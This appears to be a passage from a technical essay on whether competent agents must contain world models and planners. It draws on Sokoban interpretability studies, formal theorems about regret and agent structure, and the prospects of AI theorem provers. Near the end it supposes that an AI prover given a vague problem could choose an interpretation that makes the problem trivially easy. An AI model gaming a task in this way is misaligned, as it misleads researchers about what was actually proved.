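The strongest evidence for all four steps in one system comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent trained for 250 million steps without an explicit model. The agent's memory is laid out like the 8 × 8 board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. It runs three rounds of computation before every move.

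They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To find plans, they trained linear probes on one square's 32 numbers at a time. One probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Both did far better than probes given only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When they held the agent still for five steps, the arrows predicted its later actions more accurately.

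To test whether the agent acts on these plans, the experimenters built levels with a short route and a long one. They then edited the memory to erase the short route and start the long one, using the directions that the probes had learned. An edit counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. The success rates over 200 levels of each kind were:

| Edited route | Layer | With the probe's directions | With random directions |
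|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent's | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Agent's | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box's | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Box's | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the plans affect behaviour. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples in which a route appears, runs into an obstacle and is replaced by another.

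The probes read a plan, which isn't yet a world model. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the model in the weights of a similar agent. The agent has 96 channels, each holding one number per square, and the researchers identified 59 of them as path channels. A high value in a "right" channel, for example, means a box on that square will go right. When they erased the path channels' stored values at each step, the agent's solve rate dropped by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing just 37 randomly chosen path channels still caused a 41.3% drop.

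The network extends its plans with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies at every square. If a "right" channel is active on one square, a kernel activates it on the next square to the right, where the box would end up. These weights therefore encode part of a transition model. Routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Walls produce negative values, which travel back along a route and erase it. Where two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. Multiplying the kernels by 1.4 let the agent solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of kernels in four more networks they had trained separately.

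This is close to what the conjecture predicts, and it arose in an agent whose designers had not built in a model or a planner. But the same kernels both encode how a box moves and extend the plan. Wentworth's definition requires a world model and a search process that communicate through a narrow interface, and this agent doesn't seem to have such an interface. It may be a real example of the entanglement that Flint described.

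The Sokoban results also aren't an instance of Theorem 1. A box pushed into a corner stays there, so the environment is not communicating, and the agent has only one kind of goal. The agent's design also helped, since its board-shaped memory and repeated rounds of computation both suit planning. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a more ordinary network, but say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

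### Is this evidence circular?

Richens and colleagues warn in a footnote that this kind of experiment risks circular reasoning. Researchers edit what they take to be an agent's world model, then look for behaviour that would suit the altered world. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that an agent that behaves well under a large enough family of changes must have a causal model. Assuming that the agent will respond consistently is therefore much the same as assuming that it has a model.

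The warning is right about the assumption, but an experimenter can measure consistency without assuming it. The edits in Sokoban could have failed, as most edits with random directions did. If consistent behaviour under edits implies a model, observing that behaviour is evidence for a model. The more serious limitation is that two kinds of edit, on 200 levels each, cover far less than the family of changes the theorem requires.

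Circularity can still enter through the choice of decoder. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the theory of causal abstraction, a framework for claims about mechanism. In this framework, a network implements an algorithm if some map links the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, and changing the activations has the same effect as changing the matching variables. If researchers can keep adjusting the map until the effects match, the match shows very little. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, a sufficiently flexible map can link any neural network to any algorithm.

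Bush and colleagues avoided most of this problem. They fitted linear probes only to predict future moves, then used the probes' directions to edit plans in levels they had built for the purpose.

### One network, several explanations

Even with restricted methods, a network may have more than one acceptable explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tests this on networks that learn simple logical functions and are small enough that every candidate explanation can be listed. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the causal test on the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network.

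So for some networks, the field's usual criteria don't identify a unique algorithm that the network runs. Narrower questions can still have a unique answer. He, Wu and colleagues (*Same behavior, different mechanism*, 2026) fix the components in advance and ask how few of them carry a given piece of information. Their test copies the activations of some components from a run on one input into a run on another, and checks whether the output follows the copied values.

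Thirty recurrent networks learned to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, all with 100% accuracy. Interventions revealed a difference between the networks that their behaviour could not have shown. The smallest set of units that carried the answer, with a success rate above 90%, had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

They also prove a minimum for how much evidence such a claim needs. Let D* be the average information one trial provides for distinguishing the network from the most similar one for which the claim is false. If D* is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. Otherwise, a test that is sure to confirm a true claim, and wrongly confirms a false one with probability at most α, needs an average of at least ln(1/α)/D* trials. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, the minimum is about 300 trials. In seven language models,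 their method certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits. But "these two components carry the answer" is a much more modest claim than "this network plans", and nobody has put the claim about planning into a form that such a test could certify.

### Comparing the outside model with the inside one

If a network has both a model that we can infer from its behaviour and one that we can decode from its activations, do the two agree? The closest test is in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), in which Vafa and others trained transformers to predict a taxi's next turn in Manhattan, then reconstructed a street map from the routes the networks produced. They favoured the networks by using real streets wherever a route allowed it, but the map still looked little like Manhattan.

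*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) finds a highly faithful map inside one of these networks, trained on random walks. The network tracks its position using a rolling window of earlier positions, and edits to its activations show that it uses the map to navigate. The reconstruction from outputs could not distinguish a bad map from a good one used badly, so it underestimated the map. Richens and colleagues expect the same kind of underestimate for an agent with a good model and a faulty planner.

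An internal measure can also improve while a behavioural one gets worse. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) applies both kinds of measure to networks trained on the Manhattan routes. When a network learned to predict several turns at once, its hidden states for different routes to the same place became more alike. It also did better on a behavioural test of whether it treats such routes alike, but slightly worse on a test of whether it distinguishes different situations.

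Neuroscientists have a method for inferring an agent's beliefs from its behaviour and then looking for them in its neural activity. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Daptardar and colleagues, 2020) looks for the internal model under which an agent's actions would be rational, even if that model is wrong. This resembles the variant of Theorem 1 that recovers M, and it also assumes that there is a model to find. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (Wu, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) connects the inferred beliefs to neural activity. In a summary of this work, the neuroscientist Xaq Pitkow describes applying it to an artificial network trained to forage, where the researchers inferred the network's beliefs from its behaviour and then found the activity that implemented them.

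Researchers have compared models recovered from an agent's behavior with models decoded from its internals, but no one seems to have published a test that runs the procedure from Theorem 1 on a trained network and compares the result, entry by entry, with a transition table decoded from the same network. The 20-state environment of Richens and colleagues would be large enough. An experimenter could train a network on many goals, decode one row of its internal table, edit that row and run the extraction procedure again. If the extracted row changed by the same amount and the other rows did not change, the model recovered from behavior would be the one the network was using.

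### Memories that agree up to relabelling

Nayebi's Corollary 5 sounds as though it reaches the inside of an agent by proof alone. It concerns two agents that bet on the same tests. For each test, a history gets the label "yes" if the chance of success is at least ½ + γ, "no" if it is at most ½ − γ, and "unclear" otherwise. Call the full list of labels the history's profile. The corollary makes three assumptions:

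- The regret of both agents, averaged over pairs of histories and over tests, goes to zero.
- Both memories are minimal, so they never separate two histories with the same profile.
- If two histories have different profiles, the evaluation includes a test on which they call for opposite clear bets, and draws such tests with positive probability.

Low regret then prevents either memory from merging histories with different profiles, and minimality prevents it from splitting histories with the same profile. Both memories therefore sort histories into the same groups, so each state of one memory corresponds to exactly one state of the other, at least for histories that the evaluation covers.

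This still leaves the mechanism open. Take the robot whose camera works on every other tick, and suppose the only test is whether the camera will show the Ditch if the robot chooses Fast again. As before, the probability is 1 if its last move was Fast in the Ditch and 0.3 if it was Slow at the Dock. One robot follows a written rule that stores a 1 after the first history and a 0 after the second. Another calculates the probability from a transition table, stores a 0 if it is above a half and a 1 otherwise, and deletes the calculation. Their memories match once we swap 0 and 1, but only the second robot has a table.

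The assumption about opposite bets also excludes ordinary cases. Suppose the robot saw the Dock, chose Fast and then saw a blank image. The chance that Fast will now show the Ditch is 0.51, so the label for γ = 0.2 is "unclear". One robot can store this history in the same memory state as the history for which that chance is 1, since "yes" is the better bet for both. Another can give it a separate memory state. Both robots are minimal in Nayebi's sense and have no regret, but their memories do not match. Minimality is also a strong assumption, because an agent with spare memory can remember things it never needs and still bet just as well.

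### Candidate definitions of agent structure

Altair's template needs a function, struct, that gives every policy a score from 0 to 1. Several existing definitions could supply part of it.

Wentworth's criterion requires narrow interfaces around the world model and the search process. Statisticians call such a boundary a Markov blanket: once we know what crossed it, we can learn nothing more about the inside from the rest of the system. One could score this by measuring how much information bypasses the interface, though the Sokoban agent might then score badly even though it forms plans.

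Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define a world model by factoring a network's computation. Let an observation x of the world w produce activations z, which then produce the output. The network contains a world model if a simple function g of the activations gives a simple description of the world:

g(z) = φ(w).

In their example, w is a living room, φ(w) is a robot vacuum cleaner's position on a floor plan, and g reads that position from the robot's network. Further conditions rule out trivial cases. The model is "learned" if no equally simple function could compute the description directly from the observation, and "emergent" if none could compute it from the output. It is "causal" if some feature of the output depends only on the description. They leave the effects of actions to future work, so a robot could meet every condition without predicting what Fast does.

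A third approach is to check whether we can consistently interpret a system's internal states as beliefs. An interpretation assigns a probability distribution to each state, and it is consistent if every change of state matches the update required by Bayes' theorem. But one system can have several consistent interpretations. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021) notes that the system's dynamics cannot determine which is correct, and *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) adds that the observer chooses between them.

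For example, suppose the robot's memory just counts landings in the Ditch and misses. One observer might read the counts as the beliefs of a robot that started with an open mind about P, and another as the beliefs of a robot that started fairly confident that P was near a half. After 7 landings and 13 misses, the first reading might give an estimate of 8/22, or 0.36, and the second 12/30, or 0.40. Both follow Bayes' theorem exactly. Only the way the robot uses the counts to choose actions could favour one of the readings.

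### A candidate bridging theorem

Requiring a simple decoder and successful edits is not enough to define a stored model, because a plain list would meet both requirements. If the list records the robot's opening for each 20-trial goal as 1 for Slow and 0 for Fast, the sum of the entries divided by 20 is the estimate of P, so a linear decoder can read the model. Changing the entries also changes what the robot does. The planning robot differs in that one stored number affects its choices for every goal. After an oil spill, the engineer only has to correct a few entries in the planning robot's table, but has to go through the other robot's whole list.

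A theorem that connects competence to a stored and consulted model could use this difference. Fix a class of environments with the same states and actions, a limit on agents' resources for each goal depth n, and classes of decoders and edits that are too simple to do any planning themselves. The statement would be:

For every ε > 0 and η > 0, there exist a number m, a depth n₀ and a regret limit δ > 0 such that, for every n ≥ n₀, every environment P in the class, and every agent within the resource limits whose regret in P is at most δ on all goals up to depth n, there exist a block B of the agent's stored data, a simple decoder D and a simple edit rule E that satisfy two conditions:

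1. *Storage.* D(B) is within ε of P for every transition.
2. *Use.* For every environment P' in the class that differs from P in one row, E changes at most m numbers in B and nothing else, and the edited agent has regret of at most η in P' on all goals up to depth n.

Because m is quantified before n, the size of the edit cannot grow with the number of goals. This is meant to exclude lists of answers. B, D and E are quantified after the agent because different agents may store their models in different places and formats. The resource limits must allow at least one competent agent, or the statement is vacuously true.

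Theorem 1 gives the storage condition if B can be the whole program and D can be the extraction procedure. The rest is unproved, and the statement as written is probably false, because an agent with an encrypted table can be as competent as any other even though no simple decoder can read the table. Either the resource limits must be tight enough to rule out decryption, or "every agent" must become "most agents". A counting argument supports the second option. If a decryption routine takes 200 bits, programs that contain it are about 2²⁰⁰ times rarer than similar programs without it. A longer key doesn't make them rarer, because there are also more possible keys. But training does not sample programs uniformly, so a theorem about most programs might not apply to trained ones.

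What is true of "most" agents also depends on the process we imagine producing them. In the comments under Wentworth's post, Eigil Rischel argued that a computer loaded with a prepared exploit isn't a real counterexample to the conjecture, because hardly any computer would contain one unless a programmer had put it there. Flint replied that hardly any lump of atoms contains a programmer either, and that an exploit is much simpler than a person.

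The use condition may also be too strong. A competent planner might save time with shortcuts that work only in its own workshop, such as never considering Slow at the Bench. Such a planner would contain and consult a model, but could still do badly after an edit.

### What a planner and values would add

Proving this theorem would not show that the agent contains a planner, because neither condition requires the agent to compare plans. The switching-point agent satisfies both conditions on the diagnostic goals alone. Its list is the block B, the decoder divides each entry by 50, and correcting one row of the model changes at most 20 entries. It fails only when the conditions also cover other goals.

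A third condition could require that, for each goal, some part of the agent holds predictions, calculated from B, of how likely at least two courses of action are to succeed, and that swapping these predictions swaps the agent's choice. Researchers could test this with the kind of intervention He and colleagues used. Flint's agent would be a borderline case. The robot with the running total never holds two separate predictions, only a quantity proportional to their difference, but reversing the sign of that quantity would reverse the robot's choice.

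In Theorem 1 the goal is an input, so the agent doesn't have to store any goals of its own. For an agent that does have its own goals, the theorem would also have to establish that there is another block, V, such that edits to V change the outcomes the agent aims for but not its predictions, and edits to B change its predictions but not the outcomes it aims for. If a robot never uses Fast, its behaviour alone doesn't show why, but an engineer could correct its estimates for Fast and see whether it starts to use it. If it doesn't, a stored penalty for landing in the Ditch becomes the more likely explanation.

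The Sokoban agent suggests that such a condition would miss some preferences. The agent lost 0.1 points for every step during training, and it prefers short routes. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that its path channels do not record a route's length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because its search connects a box to a target along that route first. By exploiting this, the researchers could make the agent take the longer of two routes. Its preference for short routes comes from the timing of its search, so editing a stored value would not change it.

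## Which gaps automated theorem proving could close

By December 2026, AI systems had proved some of the best-known conjectures in mathematics. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to approximate the answers to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, said that it introduces "a completely new bizarre code" (quoted in Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). Also in October, staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents that translated the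 classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages, into Lean in 24 days, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

All three projects began from an exact statement. The agent-structure conjecture doesn't have one yet, but some of the gaps around it do.

The Unique Games proof was one of 372 results that OpenAI released together. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model had tried about 4,000 major open problems, so it produced results on about 9% of them. They estimate, very roughly, that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. At that price, a small field like agent foundations could afford to try all of its precisely stated questions.

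### Sorting the gaps

A gap suits a prover, meaning an AI system that searches for proofs, if it has a formal statement and if a disproof would be as informative as a proof. It also helps if no premise is a fact about a real system that somebody would have to measure. The main gaps sort like this:

| Gap | Formal statement | What a negative answer would give | Facts to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
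| Best possible precision | Yes | A better extraction procedure | None |
| Randomising agents with δ of 1/2 or more | Yes | An agent that hedges between more environments | None |
| Goals about observations | Yes | A visible feature that a good agent can ignore | None |
| Time penalties | Yes | Two environments with the same best policy | None |
| A finite set of goals | Yes, for each set | Two environments that the goals don't separate | None |
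| Limited memory and time | Needs a definition of "planner" | A short, fast agent that doesn't plan | None |
| Training of simple learners | Partly | A learner that ends up with a list | None |
| Stored and consulted models | Needs exact limits on decoders and edits | A competent agent without such a model | None |
| Whether a given robot or network is competent | No | – | Its regret |

The first five are ready now, and a little work on each shows how much room there is.

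### How precisely a policy reveals a probability

The proof of Theorem 1 uses only the diagnostic goals, but the other goals turn out to reveal much more.

Take the robot with the worn wheel, for which P is 0.35, and 20 trials of Fast at the Dock. There are 184,756 patterns with exactly 10 landings in the Ditch and 167,960 with exactly 11. The engineer can offer the robot this choice:

- open with Fast, and then get one of c listed patterns with 10 landings;
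- open with Slow, and then get one of d listed patterns with 11 landings.

The chances of success are cP¹⁰(1 − P)¹⁰ and dP¹¹(1 − P)⁹, so Fast is the better opening exactly when P is below c/(c + d). If the engineer keeps c + d at 167,960, this threshold moves in steps of about 0.000006, so a perfect robot's choices reveal P to within that amount. The diagnostic goals, also at depth 41, guarantee P only to within 0.05. Each extra trial nearly doubles the number of patterns, so for a perfect agent the error can shrink exponentially with depth.

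Most of this no longer holds if the robot is allowed some regret. If δ is 0.04, the robot only has to choose correctly when one chance is more than about 4% larger than the other. That leaves an uncertainty of about 4% in the odds, or 0.009 in P, and adding trials doesn't reduce it. But the engineer can reduce it by comparing patterns with 5 landings to patterns with 15. The ratio of the two chances then depends on the tenth power of the odds, so the same 4% allowance leaves an uncertainty of only 0.4% in the odds, or 0.001 in P. If the difference in landings grows in proportion to N, the error is of order 1/N for any fixed δ below 1 and any fixed P strictly between 0 and 1. The bound in Theorem 1 shrinks only as 1/√N.

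Can any procedure do better than 1/N? That is a question for a prover, and one way to write it is:

> **Statement 1.** For every δ strictly between 0 and 1 there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every depth n, there exist two finite, communicating environments P and P' with the same states and the same actions (at least two), and a deterministic goal-conditioned policy π, for which
>
> (a) π succeeds in each environment with at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability, for every goal of depth at most n and every starting state; and
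>
> (b) |P(s' | s, a) − P'(s' | s, a)| ≥ c/n for some transition.

If the statement is true, no procedure that uses only the policy can guarantee an error below c/(2n). One reason to expect it to be true is that if success at a goal of depth n depended on only n random events, changing P from 0.5 to 0.5 + c/n would change the probability of any outcome by at most a constant factor. A policy that was optimal in one environment would then do nearly as well in the other. But a sub-goal such as "eventually reach the Dock" has no time limit, so a goal with many alternatives might depend on far more than n events. If that makes the statement false, the disproof will contain goals that can be used to estimate P more precisely than any known so far.

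### Hedging between more than two workshops

For a randomising agent with a δ of 1/2 or more, the most we can hope for is a short list of tables that includes the right one. A natural guess is that two tables are enough if δ is below 2/3.

With three actions, the guess is right. Suppose one policy had a δ of 0.6 in three workshops whose tables clearly differ. The engineer offers a goal with three alternatives, one for each table. Each alternative starts with a different action and then requires the results of a long series of trials to be close to its table. If the series is long enough, then in each workshop the matching alternative succeeds at least 99% of the time and the other two together at most 1%. To reach 40% of the best achievable success in a workshop, the robot has to start with the matching action at least 39% of the time. It chooses its first action before seeing anything that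 distinguishes the workshops, so its probability of choosing each action is the same in all three. The three probabilities would then add up to at least 117%, which is impossible. By the same argument, k tables are enough if δ is below k/(k + 1) and there are more than k actions.

With only two actions, the guess is wrong. Arrange the Dock, the Bench and the Ditch in a ring, and let the robot move without any randomness:

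| Workshop | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| A | stays put | moves one place on |
| B | moves one place on | moves two places on |
| C | moves two places on | stays put |

Whichever action the robot takes first, its next position shows which workshop it is in. So it can choose its first action by tossing a coin, then follow the best policy for that workshop. The coin picks the best first action half the time, so the robot gets at least half the achievable success on every goal in all three workshops. A δ of 1/2 is therefore compatible with three tables. The same construction with more places in the ring gives as many tables as there are places.

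Goals with more alternatives help if the agent has enough actions to commit to one alternative in a single move. With two actions, committing takes several moves, and the agent can learn from what it sees between them. Finding how many alternatives are needed for two actions and a δ between 1/2 and 1 is a well-posed problem, and the answer must depend on the number of states.

### What goals about observations reveal

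Goals about a warning light can't separate two workshops in which the light behaves identically. Cifuentes leaves open what such goals do reveal, and the obvious guess is everything else:

> **Statement 2.** Let P and P' be two finite, communicating, partially observed environments with the same observations and the same set of at least two actions, each with a fixed starting state. Suppose that some finite plan of actions produces some sequence of observations with different probabilities in P and P'. Then there exist δ > 0 and a depth n such that no deterministic policy has regret of at most δ in both environments on all goals about observations and actions up to depth n.

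If this is true, an agent that does well enough on such goals reveals only how its observations respond to any plan. A counterexample would be an environment with a visible pattern that even an excellent agent never needs to know.

Nayebi's sealed crate shows why the environments have to be communicating. The crate opens only once, and bets reveal its odds only if lotteries are added. In a communicating environment, events recur, so a lottery might be built into the goal itself. For example, a goal could fix the robot's actions for a long time, divide that time into ten equal stretches, and count how often the light flashes in each. If the counts vary at all, the chance that the first stretch has the most flashes should be close to one in ten, whatever the underlying rate. A proof would have to show that every environment with any randomness provides lotteries like this.

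### Time penalties and short lists of goals

A penalty for slowness breaks the existing proof. Suppose success at tick t counts for 0.9ᵗ, and Slow frees the robot from the Ditch one time in ten. Each landing in the Ditch now delays the robot a lot, so the alternative with many landings loses value. In the original workshop with that one change, Fast leads from the Dock to the Ditch with probability 0.3, but a perfect robot switches at about 0.21 on long diagnostic goals.

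With different goals, the engineer can still recover P from a perfect robot that has a camera and sees where it is. Every pattern listed in these goals has exactly 9 landings in the first 19 trials, so the time lost in those trials affects both alternatives equally. One alternative lists c patterns that end with a landing and the other lists d patterns that end with a miss, so the comparison is between cP and d(1 − P). The two opening moves may still take different times to get the robot to the Dock, but the engineer can correct for this by asking again with the openings swapped and taking the geometric mean of the two estimates of the odds.

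A blind robot doesn't know whether its last trial ended in the Ditch, so it can't choose the quickest way back, and its best plan depends on all the listed patterns at once. The cancellation no longer works. It is an open question whether some other family of goals would work, and the question is easy to write down.

For a finite set of goals, a known algorithm can in principle settle some questions without a clever prover. One example uses the three-place workshop, a short list of rewards, and policies that depend only on the present place. The claim "Two workshops that share a best policy for every reward on the list never differ by more than 0.1" is about 24 real numbers, 12 for each workshop, and uses only addition, multiplication and inequalities. In the mid-twentieth century, the logician Alfred Tarski published an algorithm that decides every statement of this kind. The obstacle is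 its running time, which grows extremely fast with the number of variables. A prover would be more useful for finding a rule that covers whole families of goals, such as all goals that involve only one place.

### Testing a definition of agent structure

The other mathematical gaps need definitions before anyone can state them fully. Provers can still help by testing a definition as soon as somebody proposes it.

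Suppose a researcher proposes a formula for struct, the score that is meant to be 0 for a lookup table and 1 for an ideal agent. The prover gets the formula, a performance measure and a length limit, and has to settle whether some policy within the limit performs almost perfectly and scores 0. Three kinds of definition fail quickly:

- *The score depends only on behaviour.* For a run of fixed length, an ideal agent and a big enough table can behave identically, so they get the same score. No such formula can give 1 to one of them and 0 to the other.
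- *The score checks only that a planner is present.* A program can run a planner, discard the result, and take its action from a list. It scores 1.
- *The score requires the world model to sit in one block.* Replace each stored probability by two random-looking numbers that add up to it, and keep one in the block and the other in the planning code. The robot behaves as before and its program is only slightly longer, but the block by itself contains no information about the workshop. It scores 0.

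The last example is a planner that scores 0, so most people would blame the definition. If the prover found a short list of tricks that performed perfectly and also scored 0, that would be evidence against the conjecture. The prover can't distinguish these cases, so a person has to check each policy it finds. After a few rounds, though, the surviving definitions would at least have no known loopholes.

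The missing theorem about limited resources also needs a definition of "planner", but in small cases a computer can list the candidates before anyone writes one. There are about two billion programs of at most 30 bits. If each is allowed a fixed number of steps per action, a computer can run them all in a tiny environment with a deadline and print the ones that do well. Researchers could then see whether the shortest successful programs look like planners, and where a definition would have to draw the line. Thirty bits isn't much room for a planner, so the programming language would have to include operations such as looking up a transition probability.

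For training, part of the problem is ready. Give a robot one adjustable weight θ for each diagnostic goal, and let it open with Fast with probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If F is the chance that opening with Fast succeeds, the robot's overall chance is qF + (1 − q)(1 − F), and its rate of change with θ is

q(1 − q)(2F − 1).

This is positive whenever Fast is the better opening and negative whenever Slow is, so gradient ascent with small steps always moves towards the better bet. With enough training, the robot's 240 weights will determine the workshop's transition table to within the usual error. This is a complete but very small theorem about training, and it shows that training puts the information into the policy as a list.

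Finding out whether training ever favors a stored model over a list requires studying learners in which different goals share weights. A two-layer network trained on the same 240 bets would be a reasonable next case. The bridging theorem, which would connect competence to a stored and consulted model, needs similar preparation, because someone has to specify exactly which decoders and edits count as simple.

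### A conjecture that avoids defining structure

Another conjecture in AI safety has the same general form but is stated exactly. In *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), the Alignment Research Center conjectured that if a circuit behaves in a sufficiently surprising way, that behavior has a short explanation.

The circuit maps 3n bits to 3n bits and is reversible, so different inputs always give different outputs. Surprisingly, no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled them at random, each would have about a one in a thousand chance of giving an output ending in ten zeros, so we would expect about a thousand such cases. Having none is an enormous coincidence unless something about the circuit's construction prevents them.

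The conjecture is that there is a fast checking algorithm that takes a circuit and a piece of advice, and has two properties. For every circuit with the surprising behaviour, some reasonably short piece of advice makes the algorithm accept. For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The agent-structure conjecture is also a claim that unusual behaviour implies internal structure. But the Alignment Research Center didn't have to define "explanation". An explanation is whatever the checker accepts, and the second property stops the checker from accepting everything. A definition of agent structure could likewise avoid specifying what a planner looks like. It could require a short piece of advice about a program that lets a fast algorithm predict how the program would act after a given change to its goal or environment.

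A conjecture can be stated exactly and still be hard to settle. If P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, then a fast algorithm could detect the surprising behaviour without using the advice, and the conjecture would be true. Disproving the conjecture outright would therefore also prove that P and NP differ, which is a much more famous open problem. A prover could still refute the conjecture under some standard unproved assumption, and no similar barrier to proving it is known.

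### Proving the wrong statement

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that this statement is the intended one. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction central to its survey of AI and formal mathematics.

For famous problems, people check carefully that the formal statement matches the original problem. Two of the four criteria that the Lean and Mathlib communities applied to the Riemann proof concern the statement. Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that version. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs a similar comparison for all five main theorems in the release. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof of part of the Yang–Mills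 problem, which concerns the equations behind three of the four fundamental forces. A committee of five physicists checked that the Lean version corresponded to the problem, and approved the result on 10 November, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Most of the 372 results had no such check at first. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

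World-model theorems are more exposed to this risk, because few people have examined their statements. Theorem 1 says that for a competent policy "it is possible to define" an estimate within a certain distance of P. A careless translation would be:

for every P and every π that is competent in P, there is a P̂ with |P̂ − P| ≤ the bound.

A prover can finish this in one line by choosing P̂ = P. The intended statement puts the procedure first:

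there is a function D such that, for every P and every π that is competent in P, |D(π) − P| ≤ the bound.

The same words in English can mean either.

Leaving out a condition can make a good theorem false as stated. Cifuentes's definition of an environment allows a single action, but the proofs need at least two. With one action, the only possible policy is optimal for every goal in every environment, so it reveals nothing about the environment, and an automated prover given the theorem as printed would disprove it. Cifuentes's theorem about goals with two alternatives also assumes competence only at goals of depth exactly 2n + 1, while its proof starts with a question of depth 3. Adding sub-goals that are always true fixes this. Neither slip affects the ideas, and readers would correct both without noticing.

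A statement can also be true because nothing satisfies its premises. Statement 2 allows a small regret to avoid this problem, since in some environments no policy has zero regret. Suppose a robot has to press a button once, at a moment of its choosing, so that a warning light is on at the next tick, and a hidden state makes the light more likely to be on. The longer the light has already been on, the better the robot's chances. Waiting for a longer run always helps a little, so no policy is optimal. Any theorem about perfect agents in this environment would be true but useless, because no such agent exists.

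Leech and colleagues report that, by OpenAI's own account, AI systems fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved another 27% only in special cases. The blogger thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes a prompt that told the model to "resolve" the problem and "present a full solution" even if the problem was open. These were established problems, so a solution that covers only a special case is easy to recognise. Given the same instruction and a vague problem, a system could choose an interpretation that makes the problem easy, and this would be harder to notice. Asking a prover to "prove the agent-structure conjecture" would risk this, because an error term that is always 1 satisfies the template.

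Formal checking catches other kinds of mistake. According to thezvi, none of the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew had a Lean proof. Axiom found 34 noteworthy problems in the published record while translating the classification of finite simple groups. For the world-model theorems, a sensible first step would be to put the definitions of goals, regret and environments into Lean. The existing proofs are short, and once people had examined the definitions, every later statement could reuse them.

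A proof that nobody understands is also less useful here than in some other fields. The day after OpenAI's release, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the proofs had been understood by any human yet. That would hardly matter for Statement 1, because the answer alone would settle how precise an extraction procedure can be. But much of the value of a theorem about agent structure would come from understanding why competence forces a system to plan, so that researchers could judge whether the same reason applies to systems the theorem doesn't cover.

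### Premises about real robots

Proof alone cannot close the gap in the last row of the table. An engineer who wrote a simulator knows its transition probabilities, so the regret of a policy on the 240 diagnostic goals can be calculated, and a prover could certify the result. In a real workshop, the engineer is still trying to find those probabilities. A theorem could at most establish which measurements would be enough. For example, it might show that a certain record on 50 ordinary errands, whose best achievable success rates are known, limits the error for some transitions. Somebody would still have to run the errands and check that the workshop's transition probabilities had not changed in the meantime.

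No proof can establish that a definition of agent structure captures what people mean by an agent. The Sokoban agent, which uses the same weights to predict and plan, would score low under a definition that requires separate parts and high under one that requires only plans that guide behaviour. A prover can derive the consequences of each definition, but researchers have to decide which one describes the kind of system they were worried about.
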